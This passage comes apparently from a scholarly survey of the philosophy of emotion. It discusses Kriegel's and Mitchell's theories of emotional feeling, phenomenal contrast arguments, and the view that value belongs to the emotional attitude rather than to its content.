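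Kriegel reports that after almost five years of work on the book he still couldn't say which view he found even slightly more believable. The reductive view is simpler because it doesn't add another basic kind of felt character. He therefore concludes that the other side must produce an argument that breaks the deadlock, and he leaves emotion off his official "tally" of basic kinds. The tally's six kinds are perceptual, algedonic, imaginative, cognitive, conative and contemplative (the feel of merely entertaining something).

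This verdict is about where the burden of proof lies and should not be read as a confident denial. Kriegel sounds firmer in the *Précis*, where he writes that he argues against a basic emotional phenomenology, but he limits the claim to the level of generality at which perception is a single kind. Hearing has a feel of its own and is not on the list either, so emotion's absence from the list does not imply that it lacks one. According to Zaborowski, Kriegel also considers in the book treating emotion and will as two varieties of one basic kind, an idea he takes from Brentano and that would leave the total at six.

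Parsimony can fairly decide between competing accounts only if they are otherwise equally good. Zaborowski suspects that they seem equal here because of the order of Kriegel's inquiry. Kriegel had already accepted five kinds when he came to emotion, so he had several to which he could reduce it, and he describes some of them in terms of feelings. If he had begun with emotion, he might have reduced something else to it. That seems unlikely for judgement but quite possible for desire.

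Kriegel can accept more of the four theses about feeling and value than his tally suggests. He can agree that feeling accompanies emotional evaluation, though he rejects the view that an emotion is an unfelt evaluation with sensations added. He can allow that feelings sometimes cause evaluations, and his own proposal about attention is causal. He can also accept the constitution claim, because Marta's displeasure, her urge to speak and her felt grasp of the wrong are part of her emotion's felt character, and together they make the manager's act appear bad to her. He declines to endorse Montague's further view that this felt character is of a special emotional kind. None of this commits him to the exclusivity claim, and in the early paper he accepts that some states are about things without being conscious.

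### Later work on emotion and value

In his papers on Brentano, Kriegel returns to the idea that emotions present things as good or bad, though he is expounding and defending Brentano's view there, not simply giving his own. On Kriegel's reading, a positive emotion presents its object as good when other considerations are set aside, while a decision presents its object as good all things considered. This explains why a diner who would enjoy either a banana split or a crème brûlée, but can have only one, can reasonably feel drawn to both but can't reasonably decide on both. The distinction also meets the objection about the dishes and the dog, since a decision no longer presents things as good in the way an emotion does. But desires can reasonably conflict too, so the account makes desire a kind of emotion, which Kriegel accepts.

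In *Brentano on Consciousness, Intentionality, Value, Will, and Emotion*, Kriegel rejects Brentano's fitting-attitude account of value. He prefers the view that a thing is good if it is disposed to elicit a certain type of appreciation in an ideal subject under ideal conditions. Such an account would give Montague a standard she lacks, by which Anna or Boris could be mistaken about the death, though it would still need a criterion for who counts as ideal.

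Kriegel's *Reductive Representationalism and Emotional Phenomenology* is harder to reconcile with the relaxed feeling theory. Kriegel imagines two friends who come across a dog. One feels affection for it and the other is afraid. Both experiences are about the dog, and Kriegel attributes the felt difference to how each represents it. Fear represents-as-dangerous. He denies that fearing the dog is just believing that it is dangerous and wanting it gone. He is arguing against the theory that what a conscious state represents settles what it is like, not against his own earlier view. But in his 2015 account, danger entered fear through the cognitive ingredient, as something the frightened person consciously appreciates, whereas here it belongs to the fearing itself.

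Kriegel could hold both views if representing-as-dangerous consists of the four ingredients together. He would then have to explain how a judgement with danger in its content can be part of an attitude whose content is only the dog. If it does not consist of them, representing-as-dangerous seems to be a felt character that belongs to fear alone. His list permits such a character at the level of hearing and sight, but the four-part combination was supposed to make it unnecessary.

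## Feelings towards value: Mitchell's account

Kriegel seemed to need a kind of displeasure that can be about something a person is only thinking of, such as a friend's death. Mitchell's account starts from a feeling much like this, which he calls a feeling towards value, though he does not regard it as displeasure. He defines it as a felt, valenced attitude that represents an emotion's particular object as having an evaluative property. He holds that emotions essentially involve such feelings and that these feelings cannot be built from Kriegel's four ingredients. He supports this with thought experiments about admiring a painting and sitting in a dentist's chair.

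### Being against a remark

Suppose Nadia's colleague Owen remarks over lunch that the new trainee only got her job to make up the numbers, and Nadia is indignant. She is against the remark, an attitude Mitchell calls disfavour. This attitude is valenced because it is negative, whereas amusement at a good joke would be a kind of favour. It is felt because it makes a difference to what it is like for Nadia to hear the remark. It also represents its particular object, the remark, as offensive, because the remark appears offensive to her through this feeling.

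Mitchell uses "favour" and "disfavour" as umbrella terms for pairs such as approval and disapproval, liking and disliking, and attraction and repulsion. He notes that some suit certain emotions better than others. Disapproval suits Nadia's indignation but sounds too moral for fear of a dog. In *A Nietzschean Theory of Emotional Experience*, Mitchell finds a forerunner of the idea in Nietzsche, who describes a psychologist feeling pity and contempt for the things that the masses admire. The psychologist and the masses are aware of the same things but differ in whether they favour them.

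Being against something need not be unpleasant, so Nadia may enjoy her indignation. This is a difficulty for Montague but not for Mitchell, because Mitchell uses "negative" to describe Nadia's stance towards the remark, not how pleasant her state is.

Mitchell also denies that disfavour is a desire. If Nadia wants Owen to apologise, she wants something that hasn't happened yet, whereas her disfavour responds to something that has. A desire theorist could appeal instead to a wish that Owen had kept quiet, since wishes can be about the past. But Nadia presumably wishes this because the remark already strikes her as offensive. Mitchell, following Michael Brady, makes the same point about fear. People want to flee because something seems dangerous, so the desire can hardly be what makes it seem dangerous.

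### The feeling as a vehicle

Mitchell developed this account partly to improve on Peter Goldie's idea of "feelings towards". In *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, Goldie distinguishes these feelings, which are directed at whatever the emotion is about, from bodily feelings, which are directed at the state of one's body. A feeling towards something is a special way of thinking of it with feeling, not an unfelt thought with a sensation added.

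Deonna and Teroni agreed that a theory of emotion needs something like this, but complained that Goldie's expression was "a mere placeholder" for whatever makes people aware of value. Mitchell replaces the placeholder with felt favour and disfavour. This adds real detail, since the feeling is now an attitude and not a thought, has a positive and a negative form, and is recognisable from ordinary life.

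Mitchell calls the felt attitude the vehicle of the emotion's evaluative content. In a printed sentence, the ink is the vehicle and the meaning is the content. Mitchell adapts the example of a window from Amy Kind. People usually look through the glass at what is outside, but they can also attend to the glass itself, and may then notice marks on it that don't help them see anything. Nadia's disfavour is like the glass, because it makes her aware of the remark's offensiveness. If her ears were ringing, and the ringing was not about anything, it would be like a mark on the glass.

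So while Nadia is indignant, she is not aware of her disfavour as an object. In "a feeling of disfavour", the word "of" specifies the kind of feeling, as in "a feeling of anger", not what the feeling is about. Mitchell therefore rejects Montague's claim that the feeling is always a secondary object.

Nadia can still turn her attention to her disfavour afterwards. Some philosophers, including Michael Tye, hold that when you attend to your experience of seeing a red ball, you find only the ball's redness and roundness. They call this the transparency of experience. Mitchell argues that emotions are not transparent in this way. If Nadia attended to her indignation, she would find an offensive remark and also her own disapproval of it.

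Others had already denied that emotions are transparent, but they appealed to bodily feelings. Deonna and Teroni observe that people describing fear of a spider mention things like a jolt up the spine. Mitchell replies that the jolt appears to be in the spine, so it seems to be a property of the frightened person's body and not of the experience. A defender of transparency can accept that people notice bodily properties.

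This reply seems right about jolts, but it is harder to tell whether introspection reveals disfavour. If someone asked Nadia to describe her indignation, she might just keep talking about the remark. If she said she felt against it, she might be reporting an attitude she knows she has rather than something she finds in the feeling. Mitchell accepts that his argument for the felt attitude is not conclusive.

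### Why emotion is not a kind of perception

Mitchell (2021), in *Emotion as Feeling Towards Value*, argues that it is a mistake to model emotions on perceptions, as the window comparison seems to, or on judgements or bodily feelings. Naar (2023), in *Review of Jonathan Mitchell*, describes Mitchell's account as a theory on which emotion is a distinctive kind of evaluative representation. Mitchell agrees with perceptualists that emotions represent value but disagrees with them about how.

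Mitchell sets out the differences in an earlier paper. The most important is that an emotion is a response. In his zoo example, the gorilla affects the visitor's eyes from the start, but the visitor responds to it emotionally only when he notices the open cage door. Similarly, everyone at Nadia's table hears Owen, but Nadia also disapproves of what he said. Her disapproval is part of her experience in a way that the workings of her ears are not.

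Emotions also aren't tied to any one sense. People can feel disgust at the smell, sight or sliminess of rotten food. D'Angelo (2022) likewise defends the view that emotional experience is partly non-sensory. And nobody can hear a remark without at least seeming to be in its presence, whereas Nadia can be indignant about Owen's remark when she is in bed that night. But perceptualists claim that emotions represent value in much the way that perceptions represent colour and shape, and they don't usually treat emotion as a sixth sense.

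Valence causes more problems for that claim. A perceptualist can say that indignation is a negative experience because it represents something negative. Mitchell objects that representing something negative is not enough, since Nadia could judge the remark offensive without having a negative experience. The perceptualist may reply that perceiving offensiveness differs from judging it, just as seeing red differs from judging that something is red. It does, but seeing a red thing doesn't make the experience red, so perceptualists still have to explain why perceiving a negative thing makes the experience negative. Mitchell distinguishes the negative value of the remark from the negative valence of Nadia's attitude, and holds that they match because disfavour is how people register negative value in an emotion.

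Mitchell hasn't given up the word "perception" altogether. *Two Irreducible Classes of Emotional Experiences*, a 2022 paper listed on Philosophie.ch's *Jonathan Mitchell* page, distinguishes affective imaginings from affective perceptions. Nadia could have either kind of experience, since she might be indignant at what Owen is saying now or at what she imagines he will say next week.

### Where the body comes in

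Nadia's face is hot and her jaw is tight. On Deonna and Teroni's theory, feelings like these make up her attitude to the remark. According to Mitchell's reconstruction of their view in *The Bodily-Attitudinal Theory of Emotion*, information from the face, the muscles and the autonomic nervous system combines into a single feeling of the whole body's readiness to act, which is directed at the world and not at the body. On this view, to fear a dog is to feel one's body ready to neutralise the threat, and to admire a painting is to feel one's body open up to exploring it.

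Mitchell raises two objections. One draws again on "cool" emotions, which may involve no noticeable bodily feeling. The other is that bodily feelings seem to make us aware of our bodies. The heat in Nadia's face seems to make her aware of her face, and it is unclear how it could make her aware of a remark.

Mitchell accepts that emotions involve a felt readiness to act, but suggests that this readiness often appears as a feature of the object. Nadia, for example, experiences the remark as calling for an answer. Anika Lutz gives the example of a new father who feels that he could hug the world, and Mitchell suggests that the world appears to the father as something to hug.

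The 2021 book gives bodily feelings a more positive role, which Mitchell calls somatic enrichment. Felt attitudes are not themselves bodily, but bodily feelings enrich them. So Nadia could disapprove of the remark quite coolly and still be indignant. If her face also burns, then on the natural reading of enrichment, the burning becomes part of how she disapproves rather than a separate experience. This fits how heated indignation feels without making the body essential to every emotion.

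It is harder to reconcile with Mitchell's second objection to Deonna and Teroni. If the heat in Nadia's face only makes her aware of her face, it seems to accompany her disapproval without enriching it. Goldie's view could resolve this difficulty. He holds that feelings directed at the body can still reveal truths about the world beyond it, for example that something dangerous is nearby. The heat could then help to show Nadia how offensive the remark is. But if bodily feelings help to present value, Mitchell would still disagree with Deonna and Teroni about whether bodily feeling is all there is to the attitude, but no longer about whether it can contribute to presenting the remark.

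### How an emotion makes sense to the person who has it

Nadia doesn't find her indignation puzzling. Mitchell's book aims to explain why emotions often make sense to the people who have them, and his paper on affective representation already contains the core of the explanation. According to Mitchell, people experience an object's value as having the power to motivate their attitude towards it. Nadia's disapproval ought to fit the remark, much as a belief ought to fit the facts, but the causation seems to her to run the other way, from the remark's offensiveness to her disapproval. Mitchell means that the offensiveness itself appears to her this way, not that she has a separate belief about causes.

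Mitchell adds that the power is intelligible. Offensiveness makes sense of disapproval, whereas a doctor's tap on the knee makes a patient's leg jerk without giving the patient a reason to kick, even if the patient knows exactly why it happens. Similarly, if a drug had made Nadia hostile to whatever Owen said, she might know about the drug and still find her hostility strange.

To illustrate what happens when this power is missing, Mitchell uses pain asymbolia, a condition in which people register pain but report that it doesn't bother them. He imagines a patient who has never had an unpleasant pain. Doctors teach her that certain sensations indicate bodily damage and are bad for her. She learns to grimace, say "ow" and pull away, until she does all this automatically. An observer would notice nothing unusual. But Mitchell holds that the bodily state doesn't appear to her as it does to other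 people, because she doesn't experience it as having the power to turn her against it.

The patient clearly lacks something, but the case does not show that the object appears differently to her than it would to others. Her injured hand may appear just as bad to her as anyone else's does to them, and she may simply fail to respond. Mitchell's description is more convincing for Nadia, who would explain her indignation by talking about the remark and not about herself. But even she may have to be aware of the offensiveness already to respond to it, as Müller argues against Mitchell.

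An emotion can make sense in this way without being correct. The frightened visitor on the platform over the Grand Canyon understands the fear because the drop appears dangerous. Emotions can also seem to deserve to continue. Mitchell remarks that as long as something keeps offending people, their anger at it may include a sense that the anger should last, whereas hardly anyone feels that way about a headache. He later wrote a 2022 paper on this subject, which he calls "affective persistence". Mitchell claims only that emotions often make sense, so his account allows for emotions that puzzle the people who have them, as when someone feels low at a good party and cannot say why.

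### Shame and regret

Nadia said nothing to Owen at lunch. That evening she was ashamed of her silence, and by the weekend she was no longer ashamed but regretted it. Both emotions have the same particular object and both are forms of disfavour, so we cannot distinguish shame from regret just by whether each is for or against its object.

Mitchell writes that felt attitudes may not be enough to distinguish emotions, and that emotions differ partly in the evaluative properties they represent. When Nadia is ashamed of her silence, it appears to reflect badly on the sort of person she is, whereas when she regrets it, it appears as a chance that she should have taken. The evaluative content therefore seems to distinguish the two emotions. Milona notes in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* that perceptualists too come under pressure to distinguish types of emotion by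 their evaluative contents.

But Mitchell also says that the felt attitude is the vehicle of this content. If shame and regret have different contents, and disfavour is the vehicle in both, then something in the vehicle has to differ. In his paper on affective representation, Mitchell says that the felt attitude represents its object only as "minimally good or bad". He also argues against David Bain that pleasure and displeasure are too coarse to represent thick properties such as being shameful or admirable, and a critic can use the same argument against favour and disfavour.

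Mitchell could respond that the disfavour presents Nadia's silence as bad, and that her understanding of the situation makes it appear shameful or regrettable. That is believable, but it is close to Kriegel's view, on which the thick property comes from what a person judges. It also means that the feeling does not itself present offensiveness or shamefulness.

Mitchell would do better to say that "disfavour" is a general word like "colour". Red and blue are both colours, but seeing red feels different from seeing blue. Similarly, the disfavour in shame might feel different from the disfavour in regret. Mitchell's list of paired attitudes already suggests some of this variety. On this reply, each thick property has a matching felt attitude, so the differences in how emotions feel aren't due to their content alone.

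The reply doesn't describe the difference in feeling between shame and regret. Mitchell can't appeal to the desire to hide and the hot face in shame, or to thoughts about what one could have done in regret, because he denies that the felt attitude consists of desires, bodily feelings or thoughts. Perhaps he would answer that one can't describe the attitude apart from what it presents. His *Emotional Intentionality and the Attitude‐Content Distinction* (2019) discusses whether one can specify an emotion's attitude and its content separately, and argues that the way values figure in emotional experience qualifies its content. If the two are inseparable, it may be a mistake to ask which of them distinguishes shame from regret. Even so, all we would learn about what the disfavour in shame is like is that it presents things as shameful.

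### What irreducibility leaves unexplained

An irreducible feeling is one that isn't made up of other, more familiar states, but calling a feeling irreducible doesn't explain how it represents anything. Philosophers in the tradition of Hume object that feelings lack the structure needed to represent. Mitchell points out that the other main feeling theories, from James's to Kriegel's, also take feelings to represent things, so the objection would count against all of them, though a follower of Hume would willingly reject them all.

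Like Montague, Mitchell appeals to perception, in which felt character presents properties such as redness without a separate thought. He sees no reason in principle why an emotion couldn't do the same. For anyone who accepts this view of perception, that is a fair answer to the Humean. However, it shows only that feelings could represent value. Since Mitchell argues that emotions represent their objects differently from perceptions, he can't simply adopt an account of how perceptions represent theirs.

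Antti Kauppinen holds a similar view, on which emotions are felt intuitions of value. Mitchell worries that this view replaces one placeholder with another, and the same worry applies to his own account. He says what kind of feeling Goldie's placeholder stands for, but not how such a feeling makes a remark appear offensive.

A defender of Mitchell could reply that there is no gap to fill. To believe something is already to take it to be true, so someone who asks what connects believing with truth has misunderstood what believing is. Similarly, to be against something in the way Nadia is against the remark may already be to take it to be bad. This would also explain why Mitchell thinks people cannot register something's badness through a feeling of favour.

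The comparison with belief raises a problem for Mitchell, though. On Kriegel's account, truth belongs to the attitude of believing and is not part of what a person believes. If disfavour works in the same way, badness belongs to Nadia's attitude and not to the content of her indignation. That is much closer to Deonna and Teroni's position than to Mitchell's. To keep value in the content, Mitchell would have to explain why disfavour represents its object as bad when belief does not represent its object as true.

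## Arguments from phenomenal contrast

Montague and Mitchell both hold that value is part of what an emotion presents. One way to test this is to compare two experiences that feel different and ask what best explains the difference. In *How Can We Discover the Contents of Experience*, Siegel (2007) sets out this method for vision, where a similar dispute arises. When you look at a bowl of wax cherries, your visual experience may represent cherries, in which case it is an illusion, or it may represent only red, round shapes, in which case only your belief that they are cherries is wrong. You can tell by introspection that you are not looking at an airport, but Siegel doubts that you can tell this way which description is correct.

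She therefore uses introspection only to establish that two experiences feel different. For example, you flick a switch and a lamp beside you comes on, or you flick a switch and a lamp a long way off comes on. The first experience may well represent one event as causing the other, while the second clearly doesn't. If this is the best explanation of why they feel different, then people can see causation. The same argument about emotion would go like this:

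1. Experiences A and B differ in feel.
2. The difference could come from bodily sensation, from pleasure or displeasure, from attention, from a change of thought, from a change of attitude towards the same content, or from the fact that A presents its object as having a value and B does not.
3. The last of these is the best explanation.
4. So A probably presents its object as having a value.

Siegel requires that people who disagree about the conclusion still agree that the two experiences feel different, and that B clearly not represent the property in question. The second condition is a problem for the best-known example about emotion.

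### Grief and the open cage

On The Brains Blog, Montague contrasts judging that a death is sad with feeling its sadness. Anna's first hour and her grief at the sink are more closely matched, because they concern the same death. But Montague allows that the judgement already represents the death as sad, so the difference must lie in how grief represents it.

Montague sets bodily sensation aside when she gives the example, but a small change to the story tests its role. Suppose Anna had flu when the phone rang, so her limbs were heavy and her throat was tight while she judged that the death was sad. She would have had the judgement and the sensations, yet it doesn't seem that she would have been grieving. A follower of William James could reply that the heaviness of grief differs from the heaviness of flu. That may be true, but it is hard to say how they differ without mentioning the friend.

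Attention alone doesn't explain the difference either. Anna could have spent the hour writing the death notice, concentrating on what the friend's daughter had lost, and still felt nothing. Displeasure is a better candidate, since grief hurts and the judgement didn't. But it would have to be displeasure about the death, and as Kriegel's account showed, that differs little from what Montague describes.

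A change in Anna's thoughts is much harder to rule out. At the sink she may have thought for the first time that she would never hear that voice again, or she may have finally grasped what she had been told, as Kriegel would suggest. Montague's argument requires two episodes with the same thoughts, one with grief and one without, and nothing in the story guarantees that Anna's thoughts were the same in both.

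The zoo case, which goes back to Goldie, seems to suit Siegel's method better. Before the visitor notices that the cage door is open, he watches the gorilla without experiencing it as dangerous to him, so on the face of it only the later experience presents danger. However, he has also learned that nothing now stands between him and the animal, and an experience could represent that fact without representing any value.

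*Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* (Noordhof 2018) gives a reason to take this rival seriously. People who sort chicks by sex are not conscious of the precise cues they use, and Noordhof concludes from such cases that perceptual experience has richer content than colours, shapes and other sensory properties. But he thinks this arguably does not show that people perceive values, because representing a value requires the subject to respond in certain ways. The visitor might see that the gorilla can get out, much as the expert sees that a chick is female, without yet seeing the gorilla as a danger.

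We could control for the new information by adding a keeper who notices the door at the same moment, realises just as clearly that the gorilla can reach her, and calmly slides the bolt. If the visitor's experience still feels different from hers, the new information can't be the whole explanation. But the keeper surely judges that the gorilla is dangerous, so we are again comparing a judgement with a feeling, as in Anna's case. The visitor and the keeper also differ in many more ways than Anna differed from herself an hour earlier. For example, only the visitor's heart is pounding. His attention has also jumped to the gorilla, though this probably matters less, since a gorilla that suddenly beat its chest behind a locked door would hold his attention just as completely.

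### Taking the ingredients out of admiration

Mitchell offers two further cases against Kriegel's theory that an emotion's feel consists of bodily feeling, pleasure or displeasure, felt judgement and felt desire. One reverses a strategy used by William James, who argued that if you imagine an emotion and take away the bodily feelings, nothing recognisable as an emotion is left. Mitchell imagines an emotion, takes away all four of Kriegel's components, and argues that an emotion is left. If he is right, none of the four is necessary for emotion.

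The emotion is admiration for Kandinsky's colour study *Squares with Concentric Circles*. A man in a gallery stops in front of it, looks engrossed, and says afterwards that its beauty moved him. Mitchell takes away the ingredients as follows:

- Bodily feeling: the man need not be aware of any change in his body, since admiration can be cool.
- Pleasure: he need not have a pleasant sensation, because the painting can feel good to him, in the sense that he apprehends its beauty, without his feeling good himself.
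- Desire: he has no wish to change anything. He may know the painting too well to want to explore it further, and he can go on looking without any felt desire to do so.
- Judgement: he can be moved without consciously judging that the painting is beautiful, just as he could make that judgement without being moved.

Mitchell adds that people can fear a spider they judge to be harmless without contradicting themselves by also judging it dangerous. This supports the view that emotions don't have to contain evaluative judgements. He also suggests that the same subtraction works for calm reverence towards an old friend.

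Kriegel had considered an argument of this kind and rejected it because he found it difficult to form a positive conception of such a case. Mitchell's description makes the case easier to conceive, but it doesn't remove every relevant kind of pleasure. Mitchell takes Kriegel's pleasure to be an inward awareness of something, such as a bodily sensation, as feeling good. Yet one of Kriegel's own examples is pleasure in a cup of coffee, and that pleasure presents the coffee as good. The man in the gallery could take the same sort of pleasure in the colours in front of him, and Mitchell's description doesn't rule this out. What Mitchell calls the painting's feeling good may be this pleasure. If so, the case shows only that admiration doesn't need pleasant bodily sensations, and Kriegel can agree with that.

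Even if admiration survives the removal of each ingredient alone, it may not survive the removal of all four. It might survive without desire because the man still feels pleasure, and without pleasure because he still judges that the painting is beautiful. To support his conclusion, Mitchell needs us to imagine the man with none of the four. It is then less clear that the man is still moved by the painting and not merely absorbed in it, as a restorer might be when checking the edges of the colours. Absorption isn't admiration, so attention is not a good explanation of what makes the original experience emotional, but it may well be all that is left once the four are removed.

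### In the dentist's chair

Mitchell's other case is meant to show that the four ingredients are not sufficient for emotion. A patient has routine dental work under a local anaesthetic. His neck and back are tense from lying awkwardly, and the drill touches a nerve, which is unpleasant. He wants to be rid of his toothache and consciously judges that he needs the treatment. According to Mitchell, the patient need not be feeling any emotion, but he would be afraid if he also had a felt disfavour towards the surgery, which would present it as fearsome. Kriegel had said that an argument like this could work against his view, but that he couldn't think of a suitable pair of cases.

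Mitchell defends the case by pointing out that people can have dental work without feeling any emotion, and that it is unclear which emotion the patient would be feeling. The four ingredients as described are compatible with fear, pride in one's courage, and even a masochist's joy. It would also be odd to count the discomfort itself as an emotion, since we don't usually count toothache or stomach cramps as one.

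This is a good argument against the view that any four experiences of the right kinds add up to an emotion. But the patient's experiences have little to do with one another. His tension comes from his posture, the discomfort is in his tooth, he desires healthy teeth, and he judges that the treatment is good. When Marta is indignant at the manager who took credit for her colleague's work, her displeasure, judgement and urge to speak all concern what he did, and her face is hot because of it. Kriegel can require the experiences to be connected in this way.

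Suppose they are connected in the patient too. He thinks the drill is about to hit the nerve again, finds that prospect unpleasant, badly wants it not to happen, and tenses because of it. Most people would call this fear, although we haven't added a separate feeling of disfavour. Mitchell could say that we are imagining the disfavour without noticing it. Kriegel could just as fairly say that when we add disfavour to the original case, we are imagining new thoughts about the drill. A frightened patient is unlikely to be thinking only that he needs the treatment.

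So a change of thought remains a serious rival explanation here, as in Anna's case. Displeasure does too, as long as it is displeasure at the prospect of the drill. Bodily tension and attention are weaker explanations on their own, because the patient is already tense and could follow every movement of the drill out of curiosity.

### Whether anyone can find a clean pair

These difficulties may not be limited to the four cases. In *Phenomenal Contrast*, Koksvik argues that a large class of such arguments fails. He calls them minimal pair arguments, because ideally the two situations would differ in only one mental feature, and that feature would have to explain the felt difference. In practice, he says, the closer a pair comes to this ideal, the less sure we are that the two situations would feel different at all.

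Koksvik illustrates the problem with a conclusion that nobody doubts, that seeing red feels different from seeing green. You are sitting in a dark cinema, staring at a green screen. You close your eyes, and when you open them the screen is red. Your overall experience has changed. The change of colour seems to be the obvious explanation, but people have many sensations, moods and memories at any moment, most of them brief, so a great deal else has changed as well. Each of those changes could make some difference to your overall experience, and all that needs explaining is that there is a difference. Koksvik concludes that colour is not the uniquely best explanation, and that the argument should not persuade someone who really doubts the conclusion.

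Stipulating that everything else stays the same doesn't help, because when Koksvik tries to imagine this, the situation becomes so alien that he no longer has any intuition about it. Claiming to remember a pair of experiences that differed in only one way doesn't help either, because people notice and remember little of what passes through their minds.

Koksvik seems to go too far in treating all these explanations as equally good. Suppose the screen alternates between green and red every second for a minute. Your experience will alternate with it, but a stray itch or a memory of lunch would not. Koksvik does discuss repeating the experiment, and replies that something else might regularly accompany each colour, such as slight pleasure at the green and slight irritation at a garish red.

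That reply is the important one for emotion. A stray itch at the sink is a poor explanation of how Anna's grief felt, but heaviness, displeasure and fresh thoughts about the friend accompany grief almost every time. Comparing more cases of grief therefore won't separate these accompaniments from any further feeling, and nobody can turn grief on and off every second to check. Koksvik's point about imagination damages Mitchell's argument more than Montague's. Most people have both judged that something was sad and felt that it was, but few can recall admiring a painting without any of the four ingredients. A reader who is confident that the man in the gallery would still be moved may be relying on memories of ordinary admiration, which includes pleasure.

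Cohen and Fulkerson (2025), in *A new obstacle for phenomenal contrast*, question an earlier step, the claim that the two experiences differ in feel. Someone who has learned to recognise pine trees can tell that something has changed, but perhaps only that she now recognises them. It takes a further argument to show that the trees also look different to her. Cohen and Fulkerson don't deny that people can often know by introspection how their experiences feel. They object that philosophers have mostly relied on intuition at this step, which needs evidence and more careful controls than armchair reflection can provide.

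Anna's grief almost certainly felt different from her judgement, but the gallery case is less clear. After the subtraction, we can still say that the man admires the painting, but perhaps only because Mitchell has told us he does, and not because we have found a feeling that remains.

### Describing the difference

Chudnoff, in *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology*, agrees that a felt difference alone proves little. He defends a kind of argument that adds a gloss, or description, of what the difference consists in. Chudnoff writes about thought, not emotion, which he classes as broadly sensory, but his approach could help Montague.

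Chudnoff's example is the claim that if *a* is less than 1, then 2 − 2*a* is greater than 0. You may at first consider this without seeing that it is true. Then you notice that 2*a* must be smaller than 2, and you see why it is true. Chudnoff says that you now seem to be aware of the mathematical fact itself, and he argues that no combination of sensory states could make you seem aware of something abstract. He supports this description partly by introspection, though he doesn't want to rely much on it. He also compares the experience with seeing the mail in your mailbox, as opposed to having a strong hunch that it has come. Finally, he argues that other descriptions do worse. The experience isn't just relief, for example, since a pill could relieve your tension without helping you understand the mathematics. Nor does the claim merely seem true. After a few examples, it can seem irresistibly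 true that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but you don't seem to see what makes it true.

A joke provides a similar example for emotion. Suppose Ben understands a pun and sees everyone else laughing. He is sure it is funny, but he isn't amused. A minute later it strikes him as funny. It is natural to say that he now seems to be aware of the pun's funniness, when before he was only convinced of it. This is like the difference between seeing the mail and having a hunch about it. The example also reduces the problem of a change of thought, because Ben understood the pun from the start.

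This is probably the best contrast argument available to Montague, but it now relies heavily on the gloss. As Chudnoff says, a gloss makes the argument stronger but gives opponents something to reject. Someone who thinks amusement is just a way of responding to a pun will say that Ben is now amused by it, and will deny that he seems to be aware of a further property. Even Mitchell, who thinks emotions represent value, would want a gloss that mentions Ben's felt response.

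### Intellectual experiences of value

The mathematical example suggests another rival. Perhaps the death strikes Anna as sad in the way a mathematical claim strikes people as true, and her feelings only accompany this intellectual experience. Some philosophers think our knowledge of value rests on experiences that are in some ways like perceptions. Rationalists among them take these experiences to be intellectual, while sentimentalists take them to be emotions or desires. Milona compares the two views in *Intellect vs. Affect*.

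Milona notes that arguments from how the experiences feel have not settled this dispute. Sentimentalists say that intuitions about value have a feeling component that mathematical intuitions lack. Rationalists reply, as John Balguy did in the eighteenth century, that people sometimes make sound moral judgements without any feeling. Each side doubts that the experiences the other describes exist. Montague and Kriegel ended up in much the same disagreement over Anna.

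Milona therefore proposes testing instead whether our most basic knowledge of value is of necessary or contingent truths. If a mathematical intuition comes from understanding a claim, without any information about the actual world, it is suited to necessary truths, which hold in every possible world. Emotions, by contrast, can present contingent truths. Milona imagines a woman in a stadium corridor whose favourite athlete steps on her foot and gives her an apathetic glance. Her anger presents him as having wronged her. Even if he has, this is only contingently true, because he could instead have been delirious from a head injury, in which case he would not have wronged her. Fear, too, would be of little use if we felt it only when our evidence guaranteed a threat.

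People also seem to know contingent truths about value without deriving them from necessary ones. For example, Sasha sees her elderly neighbour Hans struggling to cross the street, and she knows that it would be good to help him. She may never have thought about a general principle that covers the case, and the obvious candidates are false. It isn't good to help everyone who is struggling to achieve something, since that person might be an axe murderer. Milona concludes that if Sasha's knowledge rests on an experience of value, the experience is more likely to be affective than intellectual.

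Rationalists could say that Sasha's beliefs about value have shaped her visual experience, so she sees that helping would be good. Milona replies that the experience would then inherit its justification from those beliefs. If someone irrationally believed that all selfless acts were bad, for example, seeing them as bad would not justify the belief.

This gives Montague and Mitchell some help with Anna, because it is also a contingent truth that this death is sad, since death can be a release. But Milona addresses the argument to people who already accept that knowledge of value rests on experiences of value. Someone who thinks Sasha is just a practised judge of when people need help can accept everything in the example and reject the conclusion. The argument also concerns which experiences could justify beliefs about value, and an emotion could justify such beliefs even if its feel is not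 what presents the value.

### How far the arguments reach

The contrast between Anna's judgement and her grief shows that the two feel different. It also counts against the simplest explanations of that difference, on which grief is a judgement plus bodily sensations or extra attention. It doesn't rule out explaining the difference by a new thought, or by a combination of thought, desire and displeasure about the death.

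None of the four cases rules out a change of attitude either. Anna goes from judging to grieving, and the visitor at the zoo from watching to fearing. The man in the gallery admires the painting, and the frightened patient dreads the drill. If each of these attitudes has its own feel, the experiences would feel different even if value were not part of their content. To show a difference in content, a defender of Montague or Mitchell must either describe the contrast in terms opponents accept or argue separately against locating value in the attitude.

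Even a difference in content would not establish the constitution claim. In Siegel's method, a difference in content explains a difference in feel. For example, your experience is different when the nearby lamp comes on because you see one event as causing another. On the constitution claim, feel explains content instead, so a philosopher who thinks that content fixes feel could accept the contrast argument and still reject the claim. Montague could reply that the method uses content only as evidence about the experience and leaves open which is more basic, but she would still need an argument that feel is more basic.

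Mitchell's subtraction would have come closest to providing one. If the man in the gallery still experienced the painting as beautiful when only a feeling of favour was left, that feeling would seem to be what presented its beauty. But he may still be taking pleasure in the colours, so the case doesn't isolate the feeling Mitchell needs.

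## Whether value belongs to the content of an emotion or to the attitude

If grieving and judging are attitudes that each have their own feel, Anna's grief would feel different from her judgement even if value were no part of the grief's content. Attitudinalists agree with Montague and Mitchell that emotions are evaluative, but they think the evaluation lies in the kind of attitude an emotion is, not in its content. Deonna and Teroni defend the best-known version of this view in *Emotions as Attitudes*.

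### Belief and truth, anger and offence

Their model, like Kriegel's, is belief, in which truth belongs to the attitude and not to the content. If Nadia believes that it will rain tomorrow, the content of her belief is just that it will rain tomorrow, but because her attitude is belief, it is correct only if this is true. Grzankowski, in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, gives two reasons for keeping truth out of the content. A child can believe that grass is green before having the concept of truth. And if believing something meant believing that it is true, then believing that it is true would mean believing that it is true that it is true, and so on without end.

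Deonna and Teroni hold that value belongs to the attitude rather than to the content of an emotion. When Nadia is angry about Owen's remark, the content of her anger is the remark. Her anger is correct only if the remark is offensive, but this is because she is angry about it, not because her anger represents it as offensive. If the same remark had amused her, her amusement would have been correct only if the remark was funny.

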